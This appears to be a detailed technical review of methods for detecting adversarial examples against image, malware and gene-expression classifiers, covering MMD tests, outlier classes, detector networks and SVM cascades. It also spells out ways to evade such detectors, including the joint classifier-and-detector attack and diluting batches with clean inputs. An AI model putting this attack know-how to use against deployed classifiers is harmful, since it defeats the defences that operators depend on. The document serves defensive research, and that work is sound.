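The researchers attacked a neural network, a decision tree and a linear SVM on MNIST. They then measured the MMD, with a Gaussian kernel, and the energy distance between altered and original training images, and averaged the results over random samples of 1,000. The distance between unmodified training and test images served as a baseline. For comparison, they also mirrored, subsampled and blurred test images, changes that nobody had designed to fool a model. The October 2017 revision reports these values, here in order of MMD:

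| Change to the images | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree attack (about 1 pixel) | 0.1 | 130.71 |
| None (training against test images) | 0.105 | 130.85 |
| JSMA (about 20 pixels) | 0.14 | 137.63 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.90 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| SVM attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.32 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 213.97 |
| Gaussian blur (4 pixels) | 1.021 | 128.52 |
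| Subsampling (45 pixels) | 2.159 | 102.7 |

The February version has the two column headings the other way round. Grosse and colleagues write in the text that blur significantly increases only the energy distance. That fits the February headings but contradicts the revised ones, under which blur raises the MMD almost tenfold and slightly lowers the energy distance. The revised headings are still probably right. *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest Invehicle Network Intrusion* (Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues, 2022) applied the original researchers' code to data from a car's internal network. Its MMD values ranged from 0.02 to 0.40 and its energy distances from 2.9 to 4.2, so the MMDs were the smaller numbers, as they are under the revised headings.

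Neither column is on its natural scale. Grosse and colleagues used the biased estimate of MMD, which *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2014) defines. With a Gaussian kernel, whose values lie between 0 and 1, the squared MMD can't exceed 2 and the MMD can't exceed 1.41. The value for subsampling, 2.159, is above both limits. The energy distances are also too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two MNIST images are at most 28 apart, so the energy distance can't exceed 56.

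The public test code that the researchers cite doesn't seem to explain the scale. *Source code for src.dackar.anomalies.kernel_two_sample_test* (wangc and mandd, 2025), a modified version of that code, computes a plain average of kernel values. The numbers in each column can therefore be compared only with one another.

Even on that basis, the MMD is a poor way to tell whether somebody has attacked the images. The decision-tree attack scores slightly lower than unmodified data, and JSMA scores only a third higher. Blur scores 1.7 times as high as the highest-scoring attack, and subsampling 3.6 times as high. A threshold high enough to accept blurred digits would also accept every attack in the table.

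*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares methods for detecting changes in a model's input data, points out that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. A defender who rejected every batch with a high MMD would also reject the output of a new scanner or a slightly unfocused camera.

### How many inputs the test needs

To turn the distance into a decision, Grosse and colleagues used the kernel two-sample test of Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. They estimated how large the MMD would be by chance from 10,000 resamplings of the data, and set the significance level at 5%. They ran the test on 200 random pairs of samples at each size and called an attack confidently detected only if all 200 tests rejected. The smallest samples that met this standard were:

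| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | more than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not run | 50 |

The researchers skipped the SVM attack on MicroRNA because it barely reduced accuracy. Clean samples passed the test about 95% of the time, as expected at a 5% significance level, so an operator who rejected every batch that failed would wrongly reject about 1 clean batch in 20.

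The DREBIN results for FGSM and the SVM attack are trivial. An app either has a feature or lacks it, so every clean value is 0 or 1, while these attacks produce fractions. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such attacks easy to spot. The FGSM budgets were also large, at 0.275 on MNIST, which is more than a quarter of the brightness range, and 0.6 on the other two datasets. Adversarial examples made with smaller budgets were harder to detect.

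The MNIST result did not carry over to colour photographs in a later benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues designed the benchmark to check whether various tests detect many kinds of shift, including turning 10%, 50% or 100% of a sample into FGSM examples. They also note that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values against MNIST's 784. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Gaussian-kernel MMD test flagged 1 of 15 adversarial comparisons (7%), close to the 5% that a test at the 5% level would flag if nothing had changed. Fifteen comparisons are few, but a test that worked as well as it did on MNIST would have flagged far more of them. Later researchers blamed the Gaussian kernel for failures like this and replaced it with a learned one.

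Grosse and colleagues reduced the sample sizes by testing each class separately. They grouped adversarial inputs either by original label, comparing altered 4s with training 4s, or by the label the model wrongly assigned, comparing 4s misclassified as 9s with training 9s. Grouping by assigned label mostly worked better. It made the decision-tree attack on MNIST detectable with 50 inputs, whereas grouping by original label failed completely. For FGSM on MNIST, however, grouping by original label worked better.

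The gain for the decision-tree attack probably comes from detecting misclassification rather than traces of the attack. A 4 with one altered pixel still looks like a 4, so a batch of them differs from a batch of 9s. Unaltered 4s that the tree mistook for 9s would fail the same test. The test can detect misclassification this way only because every input in the batch is misclassified.

An attacker can weaken the test by sending clean inputs along with the adversarial ones. Suppose a share s of a batch is adversarial. The batch then has the distribution (1 − s)P + sQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q the adversarial one, and

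MMD(P, (1 − s)P + sQ) = s · MMD(P, Q).

The test uses the squared MMD, so when a fraction s of the inputs is adversarial, the signal is s² times what it would be if all of them were. When the two distributions are nearly equal, the noise in the estimate is proportional to 1/n for samples of size n, so the sample size needed grows roughly as 1/s². If 50 inputs are enough when all are adversarial, about 5,000 are needed when 1 in 10 is, and about 500,000 when 1 in 100 is.

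Grosse and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments, and that mixing in a hard-to-detect attack also reduced the test's confidence. In the car-network data of Aliyu and colleagues, detection began to worsen once clean inputs made up just over 10% of the batch for the SVM attack, and about 40% for FGSM with a budget of 0.5.

Grosse and colleagues say that an attacker cannot, in theory, mislead the test, though the sample might have to be infinite. This guarantee does not stop an attacker who needs to get only one input through.

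### From batches to single inputs

Because the test can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, Grosse and colleagues proposed a second mechanism to do so. They added an outlier class to the model and trained it to assign adversarial inputs to that class. A digit classifier then has eleven classes, and the defender rejects any input assigned to the eleventh.

The researchers trained an ordinary model, attacked it on its own training data, and then trained a new model on both the original and the altered inputs. Each training batch for the new model was two thirds clean and one third adversarial. To test the new model, they ran new attacks against it on test data. They counted an adversarial input as correctly handled if the model gave it either its original label or the outlier label.

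On MNIST, the outlier class caught 99.78% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.2 and 99.91% at 0.275, the budget used in training. At budgets of 0.5 and above, it caught all of them. It also caught 83.8% of JSMA examples, and those that got through needed more altered pixels, an average of 22.2 instead of 16.1. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the model put about 0.5% of clean digits in the outlier class.

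These attacks used the new model's parameters, which makes them a harder test than reusing examples made for the old model. But FGSM only pushes an input away from its true label and does not steer it away from the outlier class. JSMA raises the output for a chosen label, so it can steer an input toward a particular wrong digit. This difference may partly explain why more JSMA examples got through.

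The DREBIN results were much worse. Training with the outlier class raised the model's accuracy on FGSM examples only from 7.7% to 7.8%. Against JSMA, accuracy was 0.01% both before and after, and the outlier class caught none of the new examples. The attacker did have to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3, which Grosse and colleagues count as a 150% increase in the attacker's effort, but 5.8 features out of 955 is still very few.

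The researchers also tried a weaker version of JSMA, which initially needed to change an average of 6.6 features. After they trained against it, the attack never succeeded, even with up to 90 changes. The outlier class could therefore stop a weak attack on DREBIN, but not one with better feature selection.

DREBIN is the study's clearest case of a measurable divergence that did not lead to a working detector. The two-sample test reliably distinguished 50 JSMA examples from 50 clean apps, but a classifier trained on JSMA examples caught none of the ones made against it. The test used examples made for the original model, and JSMA produced different examples for the new classifier.

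On MicroRNA, the benefit of adding an outlier class depended on the type of model. An FGSM attack with a budget of 1.0 cut the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression, which has a flat decision boundary, from 95.4% to 4.3%. Adding an outlier class raised accuracy under this attack to only 12.8%. A neural network with an outlier class and just four hidden neurons reached 99.3%. Accuracy on clean data fell by two percentage points in both cases.

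Grosse and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited capacity of logistic regression. The shape of its class regions may explain this. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. FGSM pushes cancer samples toward the healthy side and healthy samples toward the cancer side. If the perturbation is large, both groups may overshoot and land on opposite sides of the clean data. A convex outlier region that covered both groups would also have to cover the clean data between them. A neural network can avoid this because its outlier region can have two separate parts.

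The researchers also considered an attacker who can't see the model's parameters but trains a copy on the same data and attacks that. On DREBIN, the defended model correctly handled 99.2% of JSMA examples from a copy without an outlier class, but only 64.2% when the attacker knew about the outlier class and included one in the copy. This knowledge helped much less on MNIST, where the model still correctly handled 93.3% of JSMA examples.

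Grosse and colleagues state that detection accuracy under such attacks is 60% at worst. But in their own MicroRNA results, accuracy fell to 12% at a budget of 1.0 when the defended model was a logistic regression and the copy was a neural network with an outlier class.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Grosse and colleagues also trained the outlier class on one attack and tested it on another, using MNIST. They present this as a test against adaptive attackers, though it changes only the attack method. A class trained on JSMA examples caught 77.2% of FGSM examples at a perturbation budget of 0.1, 96.6% at 0.275 and 99.6% at 0.6, but a class trained on FGSM examples caught only 9.6% of JSMA examples.

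Their tentative explanation is that FGSM moves inputs far from all the legitimate classes, while JSMA moves them close to other classes. A boundary that separates JSMA examples from clean digits has to run close to the clean digits, so FGSM examples fall well outside it. A boundary fitted to FGSM examples can run much further out, which leaves JSMA examples on the clean side. The errors on clean data fit this explanation. When the extra class was trained on JSMA examples, the model also assigned some clean digits to it, mostly ones that the model would have misclassified anyway. This did not happen when the class was trained on FGSM examples.

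This suggests training on the attack that stays closest to clean data, but Aliyu and colleagues found that doing so can have drawbacks. Their model classifies traffic on a car's internal network as normal or as one of three kinds of intrusion. An extra class trained on FGSM and SVM-attack examples caught about 96% of FGSM examples and 99.8% of SVM-attack ones, but only 0.7% of decision-tree examples and 0.06% of JSMA ones. The JSMA figure matters little, because the original model had classified 97.5% of those inputs correctly.

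Adding the decision-tree and JSMA examples to the training data raised detection of the decision-tree attack to 90%. But the model's accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs combined fell from 98% to 63%. The attacks had barely changed many of the added inputs, so the model was learning to classify nearly clean traffic as adversarial.

Aliyu and colleagues concluded that defenders should use MMD to choose which attacks to train on, preferring those with high values. This keeps accuracy up by leaving out the attacks that are hardest to tell from clean data, including the decision-tree attack, which had cut the original model's accuracy to 34%.

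## Neural networks trained to tell clean from adversarial images, 2017

Grosse and colleagues added their outlier class to the classifier itself, so they had to retrain it, and it lost some accuracy on clean digits. Two other groups left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to label inputs clean or adversarial. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, February 2017) trained this network on the activations of one of the classifier's hidden layers. *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, April 2017) used raw pixels instead. Both detectors worked well against the attack that supplied their training data, but often failed when the attack method or the maximum perturbation size changed.

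### A second network on the pixels

Gong and colleagues worked with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a classifier on clean images. Attack it to make an adversarial copy of every training and test image.
2. Train a second network, the detector, to separate the clean training images from the adversarial ones.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy separately on the clean and the adversarial test images.
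4. Attack the detector, starting from both sets of test images, and measure its accuracy again.

The attacks in the main experiment were FGSM and its targeted variant, which steps toward a chosen wrong label instead of away from the current one. After step 3, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Classifier, clean images | Classifier, attacked images | Detector, clean images | Detector, attacked images |
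|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 93.8% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier still labelled about a quarter of the attacked SVHN images correctly, but the detector flagged all of them, so it was responding to traces of the attack rather than to whether the attack had succeeded.

According to Gong and colleagues, one advantage of such a detector is that it sits in front of the classifier and requires no change to it. The design is about as simple as a trained detector can be, and *GAT* (2019), a later detection paper, cites it as an example of the core idea behind most detectors.

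### Smaller budgets and other attacks

To see how much the result depended on the budget, Gong and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.03. It caught 99.97% of adversarial images made at that budget and all of those made at 0.1 and 0.3, but 0.3% of those made at 0.01, which is about two and a half steps on an 8-bit brightness scale. Results on MNIST and SVHN were similar.

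A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose the detector measures only the strength of the FGSM perturbation in an image, which is 0 for clean images and ε for attacked ones. If the training images have strengths of 0 and 0.03, the cut-off with the widest margin is 0.015. Images attacked at 0.1 or 0.3 fall above the cut-off, and images attacked at 0.01 fall below it. Training at 0.01 would move the cut-off to 0.005, and the detector would catch images attacked at any of the four strengths. The model is also consistent with Gong and colleagues' remark that the detector's accuracy on a set of adversarial images was always near 100% or near 0%.

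The detector succeeded at 0.03 but failed at 0.01, so it was not merely checking for fractional brightness values. Neither budget is a whole number of brightness steps, so unrounded FGSM images would have fractional values at both, and a check for fractions would have worked at both.

The detector flagged 0.04% of clean images, so its results at attack strength 0.03 put the total variation distance between clean and attacked images at 0.999 or more, apart from sampling error. At strength 0.01, the same detector gives a lower bound of 0.003. The weaker attack may still be detectable, but the boundary that separates clean images from strongly attacked ones is in the wrong place for weakly attacked ones, even though the two attacks differ only in strength.

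Detection also depended on which attack produced the training images. A detector trained on FGSM images was over 99% accurate on FGSM images but failed on JSMA images, and one trained on JSMA images failed on FGSM images. By contrast, Grosse and colleagues found that on MNIST, an outlier class trained on JSMA examples still caught most FGSM examples. FGSM and its targeted variant, which both shift nearly every pixel by the same amount, were interchangeable as training data.

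Gong and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of FGSM and JSMA images, and it was over 99% accurate on both. That result solves the problem for a defender who knows which attacks to expect, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch an attack missing from the mixture. *NeuroTrace* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly when it trains one detector on several attacks, calling good results "multi-attack robustness" and avoiding the term "attack-agnostic".

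A defender also cannot list every attack. Gong and colleagues illustrated this with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to a classifier's training data under their correct labels. They altered an image by various combinations of the FGSM direction and a random direction at right angles to it. Adversarial training had corrected the classifier's mistakes mainly along the FGSM direction. Many combinations of the two directions still fooled the classifier, and an attacker could use any of them.

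### The second-round attack

In step 4, Gong and colleagues attacked the detector with the same kind of attack they had used on the classifier. After the attack, the detector still flagged 100% of adversarial images on all three datasets, but it also labelled 99% to 100% of clean images adversarial. Gong and colleagues considered this harmless because the detector's job is to block adversarial images, and they concluded that it was robust to a second attack.

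The test was too weak to support that conclusion. The second-round attack followed only the detector's gradient and ignored the classifier, whereas a real attacker has to fool both. Gong and colleagues planned to check whether any image that got past the detector still fooled the classifier, but no image got past.

The attack may also have left noise that the detector could recognize. Suppose the first round moved every pixel up or down by ε, and the second round did the same using a different network's gradient. Where the two moves agree, the pixel ends up 2ε from its original value, and where they disagree, it returns to that value. The remaining noise is twice as strong as the original noise, and the detector had already proved good at catching strong noise. A clean image after one round against the detector carries noise of strength ε, much like the images in the detector's training set.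 A detector that flagged all such noise would produce exactly the results seen in both tests.

Restoring every pixel to its original value would get past the detector, but the image would no longer fool the classifier. The attacker has to find a change that fools both networks, which takes a search with both in the objective. Carlini and Wagner ran such a search in May 2017 and defeated this detector and the one by Metzen and colleagues.

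### A detector attached to a hidden layer

Metzen and colleagues had already tried a joint attack on their own detector in February. Their classifier for CIFAR-10 was a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. It was right on 91.3% of clean test images. The network starts with one convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Three groups of five residual blocks follow, and each later group has more feature maps at a coarser resolution.

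Metzen and colleagues tried attaching the detector to the input image, after the first convolution, and after each of the three groups. The detector is a small convolutional network. Its layers have 96, 192 and 192 feature maps, and a last layer reduces these to two, one for "clean" and one for "adversarial". The detector averages each of these two maps over all positions to get a score, then converts the two scores into a probability that the input is adversarial. Up to two pooling layers shrink inputs from the earlier attachment points to the same resolution as those from the last one.

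For FGSM and BIM, the detector worked best when attached after the first group of blocks. Metzen and colleagues explain that the features there are already more abstract than pixels but still have the full 32-by-32 resolution. For DeepFool, attaching it after the last group worked best. A hidden layer can't contain any difference that the pixels lack, so its features must make the difference easier for a small network to learn.

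The researchers attacked 45,000 training images and paired each altered image with its original. They froze the classifier's weights, so its behaviour on clean images could not change, and trained each detector on one attack for 20 passes through the data. The L∞ limits were 1 to 4 brightness units out of 255, well below the 0.03 (7.65 units) that Gong and colleagues used in training.

If the operator replaces the classifier, a detector of this design no longer fits, because the new hidden layers produce different features. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) address this problem with a detector that takes features from several layers of a frozen classifier. They keep the main part of the trained detector and train only an adapter that converts the new network's features into a form the detector can use. Across all their experiments, which used detector-aware attacks, this gave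 a higher ROC-AUC than training a new detector from scratch, though training from scratch remained competitive when they had very little data.

### How well the hidden-layer detector worked

Metzen and colleagues define detectability as the detector's accuracy on a test set that contains every clean test image and its attacked copy. On CIFAR-10, detectability was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. Raising an attack's budget generally made it more damaging and easier to detect. Among attacks that did similar damage, DeepFool was the hardest to detect and FGSM the easiest. People could not see the changes at any of these settings.

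An accuracy of 80% on balanced data proves that the clean and adversarial distributions differ substantially, with a total variation distance of at least 0.6. However, a detector with that accuracy is still a poor basis for rejecting inputs. If it errs equally often on clean and adversarial images and 1 input in 100 is adversarial, only about 4% of its alarms are correct.

The researchers then moved to larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including palaces, bees, joysticks and Persian cats. They had 10,000 training images and 500 test images. The classifier was VGG16, an older convolutional network, and they attached the detector after its fourth pooling layer. Detectability was 85% or more for every attack and budget except the L2 version of BIM at its smallest budget, where the detector did no better than chance. That budget was 400, or about one brightness unit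 per pixel value if the change is spread evenly.

The changes were detectable, however. A detector trained on the same attack at a budget of 1,200 classified the images attacked at 400 with 78% accuracy, which puts the total variation distance at roughly 0.56 or more. The same network could therefore represent a useful boundary, but training on the weaker attack had failed to find it. Metzen and colleagues conclude that the optimiser can get stuck when the pattern is very faint. This makes it harder to solve the budget problem by training on the smallest changes that fool the classifier, because those are also the hardest to learn from.

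Apart from this case, the budget had the same effect as in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Detectors trained on small budgets worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large budgets did poorly on smaller ones.

### From stronger attacks to weaker ones

Metzen and colleagues also tested each detector on attacks that it had not trained on. On the ImageNet classes, the accuracies were:

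| Training attack | FGSM | BIM, L∞ | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM, L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| BIM, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

A detector trained on either form of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate on every attack tested. A detector trained on FGSM was only 61% accurate on L2 DeepFool, where guessing scores 50%. According to the researchers, detectors transfer between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

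The CIFAR-10 results fit that summary less well. As expected, detectors trained on BIM worked on the weaker FGSM, but detectors trained on FGSM did not work on BIM. However, detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest attack, did badly on the other attacks, while detectors trained on BIM did fairly well on DeepFool. One possible reason is that the DeepFool detectors were attached to the last group of blocks and the others to the first, so they differed in their input features as well as their training attack. Whatever the reason, a defender can't assume that the strongest available attack makes the best training data.

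In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) trained the same detector on an L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, tested it on other attacks, and concluded that unfamiliar attacks fool it easily. They drew the same conclusion from the original results. Metzen and colleagues had emphasised the cases where the detector transfers to other attacks, but a defender has to worry about the worst case, since the attacker chooses the attack.

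Newer detectors transfer better, but they still transfer best between similar attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained its detector on one attack at a time and tested it on eight. After training on FGSM, the detector averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, most of them derived directly from FGSM. Its macro-F1 score fell to 84.4% on TIPIM, which the study classifies as a physical attack and the others as digital. (Macro-F1 combines precision with the share of each class that the detector finds, averaged over the two classes.) In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, the detector trained on PGD transferred best to AutoAttack in most settings. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector transfers to unrelated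 attacks.

### Attacking the detector and retraining it

For their joint attack, Metzen and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the gradients of both networks. They note that this asks more of an attacker than access to the classifier alone, because a system usually shows users the classifier's output but has no need to show them the detector's. The attack modifies BIM. Each step moves the image to

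Clip{ x + α·[(1 − σ)·sign(∇J_cls(x, y)) + σ·sign(∇J_det(x, 1))] },

where J_cls is the classifier's loss for the true label y, J_det is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", and Clip keeps the image within the budget. Raising J_cls makes the classifier wrong, and raising J_det makes the detector less likely to flag the image. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the detector gets.

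At each pixel, both signs are +1 or −1. If they agree, the pixel moves by the full step α. If they disagree, it moves by α(1 − 2σ) in the direction that fools the classifier, as long as σ is below ½. With σ at 0.3, that is 40% of a full step. The attack therefore pushes every pixel toward misclassification, but less strongly where that would make the image easier to detect. The researchers found that they needed a small α, and used a quarter of a brightness unit. The largest change allowed in this test was one unit, so a larger step would have left little room for these adjustments.

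They counted only images that the classifier got wrong, because an attacker who only needs to get past the detector can leave the image unaltered. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. The detector had separated clean images from the ordinary attack, and this attack's changes to the images were too small to see.

Metzen and colleagues responded by training the detector against an attacker that changes along with it. They made new adversarial images for every training batch, using the detector's current gradients. They altered each image with probability ½ and drew σ at random between 0 and 1, so that the detector trained against attackers with many different priorities. They acknowledged that such training could cycle, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learns new ones, but in practice it stabilized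 without careful tuning. The detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every σ they tried.

This is a real improvement over chance, and later work, including *GAT*, returns to training against an attacker who knows about the detector. But 70% accuracy is low. If the errors fall equally on both groups, the system rejects 3 clean images in 10 and lets through 3 successful attacks in 10. The test used the same attack method as the training, at one budget, so it doesn't show how the detector would do against a stronger search. The researchers suggest two reasons why the retrained detector is harder to fool. There may be fewer inputs that fool both networks, or such inputs may lie in irregular regions that gradient descent has trouble finding. If the second reason is the main one, a stronger search would undo much of the gain.

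The experiment also shows why a divergence measured in advance is a weak guide. Metzen and colleagues point out that the data distribution is not fixed once the attacker follows the detector's gradient. A divergence measured on one set of adversarial examples therefore may not apply to the next.

### Why tiny changes are detectable

Gong and colleagues explain their results by saying that clean and adversarial images are in effect completely different datasets, even though they look alike. They say images from different attacks, FGSM and JSMA, also differ as much as CIFAR-10 and SVHN do, in that a model trained on one does badly on the other, but a model trained on both does well on both.

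The analogy with two separate datasets explains little, because it mostly restates the failure to transfer. It also suggests that transfer fails in both directions, but a detector trained at a budget of 0.01 should catch images attacked at 0.03, while one trained at 0.03 fails on images attacked at 0.01. To account for this difference, Gong and colleagues suggest that the adversarial images from a small budget form a superset of those from a larger one, which the analogy doesn't predict.

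*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) compared the averages and spreads of a ResNet's hidden activations on clean and adversarial images, using the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The gap was about as large as the gap between clean images and images with random noise of the same size, although the random noise harmed the classifier far less. By this coarse measure, adversarial images differ from clean ones largely in having added noise. A trained detector may well pick up finer differences. Testing it on randomly noisy images would show whether it does, but neither Gong and colleagues nor Metzen and colleagues report such a test.

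Metzen and colleagues take a geometric explanation from *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. If a classifier's boundary lies close to the sheet and nearly parallel to it, a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Tanay and Griffin show that a boundary can be tilted this way with almost no effect on clean accuracy if the data vary very little in some direction.

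A small example shows how such a step can be tiny and still easy to detect. Suppose each input has three coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second and third are always close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that goes by the sign of

x₁ + 100·x₂ + 100·x₃

makes practically no mistakes on clean data, because the last two terms together have a standard deviation of only 0.14. An attacker who starts from x₁ = 1 can lower x₂ by 0.015, which takes the score from about 1 to about −0.5 and changes the label. Crossing the boundary by changing x₁ alone would take a change of about 1, some 67 times as large. Yet 0.015 is 15 standard deviations of x₂, so a detector that checks x₂ will catch the attack every time.

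An attacker who lowers x₃ by 0.015 fools the classifier equally well. A detector trained only on the first attack doesn't learn to check x₃, so it misses the second attack completely. Training on both attacks makes it check both coordinates. Gong and colleagues' detectors behaved this way with FGSM and JSMA. Distance from the sheet also explains the effect of the budget, since a cut-off that catches a short step also catches a longer one in the same direction.

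Real images have thousands of such directions, so the detector can succeed only if an attack selects among them consistently. Metzen and colleagues infer from their results that the attacks they tested do. As supporting evidence, they cite universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier when added to almost any image, though many different such patterns exist. They did not measure how far their adversarial images lay from the sheet or in which direction, so the geometric account remains a plausible interpretation. It implies that detectability depends on regularities in how the attack algorithm changes images, and Metzen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add randomness to make the changes less regular.

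## Support vector machines on hidden-layer features, 2016 to 2017

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, reduced each layer's activations to simple statistics and trained linear SVMs on them to detect adversarial examples. In SafetyNet (2017), Lu and colleagues converted activations from late layers into discrete codes and trained an RBF SVM on those. Both groups argued that their detectors would be hard to attack because an attacker could not use their gradients. Later attacks on a rebuilt SafetyNet and on other defences of this kind showed that missing gradients give little protection.

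### Treating one image as a sample

Li and Li wanted to determine whether an input comes from the same distribution as normal images, so that a system could decline to label inputs that don't. They first applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the 4,096 activations of a late layer of VGG16, using 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures and 4,000 adversarial ones. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies and orders them from most variable to least.

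The adversarial images lay among the clean ones on the first two principal components, but on the last 1,000 to 1,500, where clean images hardly vary, some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's description of adversarial examples as small steps off a thin sheet of natural images, though Li and Li found the pattern in a hidden layer rather than in the pixels.

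A classifier trained on these last components separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. On balanced data, that implies a total variation distance of at least 0.98. Li and Li dropped the classifier because the last components have almost no influence on VGG16's label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces there and keep the wrong label.

They still needed a detector that worked on one image at a time, which the two-sample test of Grosse and colleagues could not do. Their solution was to treat a single image as a sample. A convolutional layer with K filters produces K numbers at each position in the picture, and Li and Li counted each position as one draw from a K-dimensional distribution. From these draws they computed:

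- the average absolute value of each principal component, scaled by its standard deviation on clean images
- the minimum and maximum of each filter's output
- the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each filter's output

With six statistics per filter, a layer with 64 filters gives 384 features, and a linear SVM learns to separate clean from adversarial images using these features. Neighbouring positions in an image resemble each other, so a filter's outputs at those positions aren't independent samples, and the guarantees of a two-sample test would not hold. The SVM doesn't need independence because it learns from labelled images which values of the statistics are usual.

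### How errors combine in a cascade

Statistics from a single layer were not enough to detect adversarial examples reliably. On AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, detection accuracy rose from 57.5% at the first layer to 79.0% at the fifth. On the nine VGG16 layers that Li and Li used, it ranged from 71.2% to 84.1%.

They therefore linked the SVMs in a cascade, a design that face detection had made popular. If an SVM labels an image normal, the system accepts the image at once. Otherwise the image passes to the next stage, and the system rejects it only if every stage flags it. Li (2017) gives the same rule in a set of slides, *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*. The design suits a task in which most clean images are easy to recognise. In early experiments on VGG16, the first stage could accept more than 80% of clean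 images without accepting any adversarial ones.

Let tᵢ be the share of adversarial images reaching stage i that the stage flags, and fᵢ the same share for clean images. For a cascade of K stages,

true positive rate = t₁ · t₂ · … · t_K and false positive rate = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_K.

Li and Li set the thresholds so that each stage caught 97% of the adversarial images that reached it on AlexNet and 98% on VGG16. Because the cascade rejects an image only if every stage flags it, each added stage misses more attacks but also reduces false alarms. At these rates, five stages on AlexNet would catch 86% of adversarial images (0.97⁵), and nine stages on VGG16 would catch 83% (0.98⁹). If each stage flagged half of the clean images that reached it, five stages would reject only 3% of all clean images.

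False alarms add up under the opposite rule, which rejects an image if any stage flags it. With the same five stages, and assuming that their errors are independent, the two rules give:

| Rule | Adversarial images caught | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if all five stages flag the image | 86% | 3% |
| Reject if any of the five stages flags it | almost 100% | 97% |

Even if each stage flagged only 5% of clean images, the second rule would reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of them.

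Carlini and Wagner describe the cascade with this second rule in their May 2017 retest and report false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Under Li and Li's rule, the rates could not have exceeded the first stage's 37% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. The detector would still have done badly, because the first stage caught only 62% of attacks on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, and later stages can't reject an image that the first has accepted.

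### Results on ImageNet

For their main test, Li and Li used the 2013 L-BFGS attack, which uses the general-purpose optimiser of the same name to find a small change that leads to a chosen wrong label. They trained on 2,000 adversarial images made this way and 45,000 clean ones, and tested on another 2,000 adversarial images and 5,000 clean ones. The training set did not contain the clean originals of the adversarial test images.

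Over 20 trials, the cascade averaged 83.4% accuracy on AlexNet, with a ROC-AUC of 0.907. On VGG16 its accuracy was 90.7%, and Li gives the ROC-AUC as 0.935. If the accuracies count every test image equally, a detector that accepted every image would score 71%, so the ROC-AUC is easier to interpret. Li and Li also trained a cascade on DeepFool images for a newer network, ResNet-50, and it had a ROC-AUC above 0.9.

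They also tested the AlexNet detector, trained only on L-BFGS images, on a different kind of attack. An evolutionary algorithm had produced 5,000 images that AlexNet labelled with high confidence, though people could not recognise anything in them. The detector separated these from clean images with 97.3% accuracy and needed only the first three convolutional layers.

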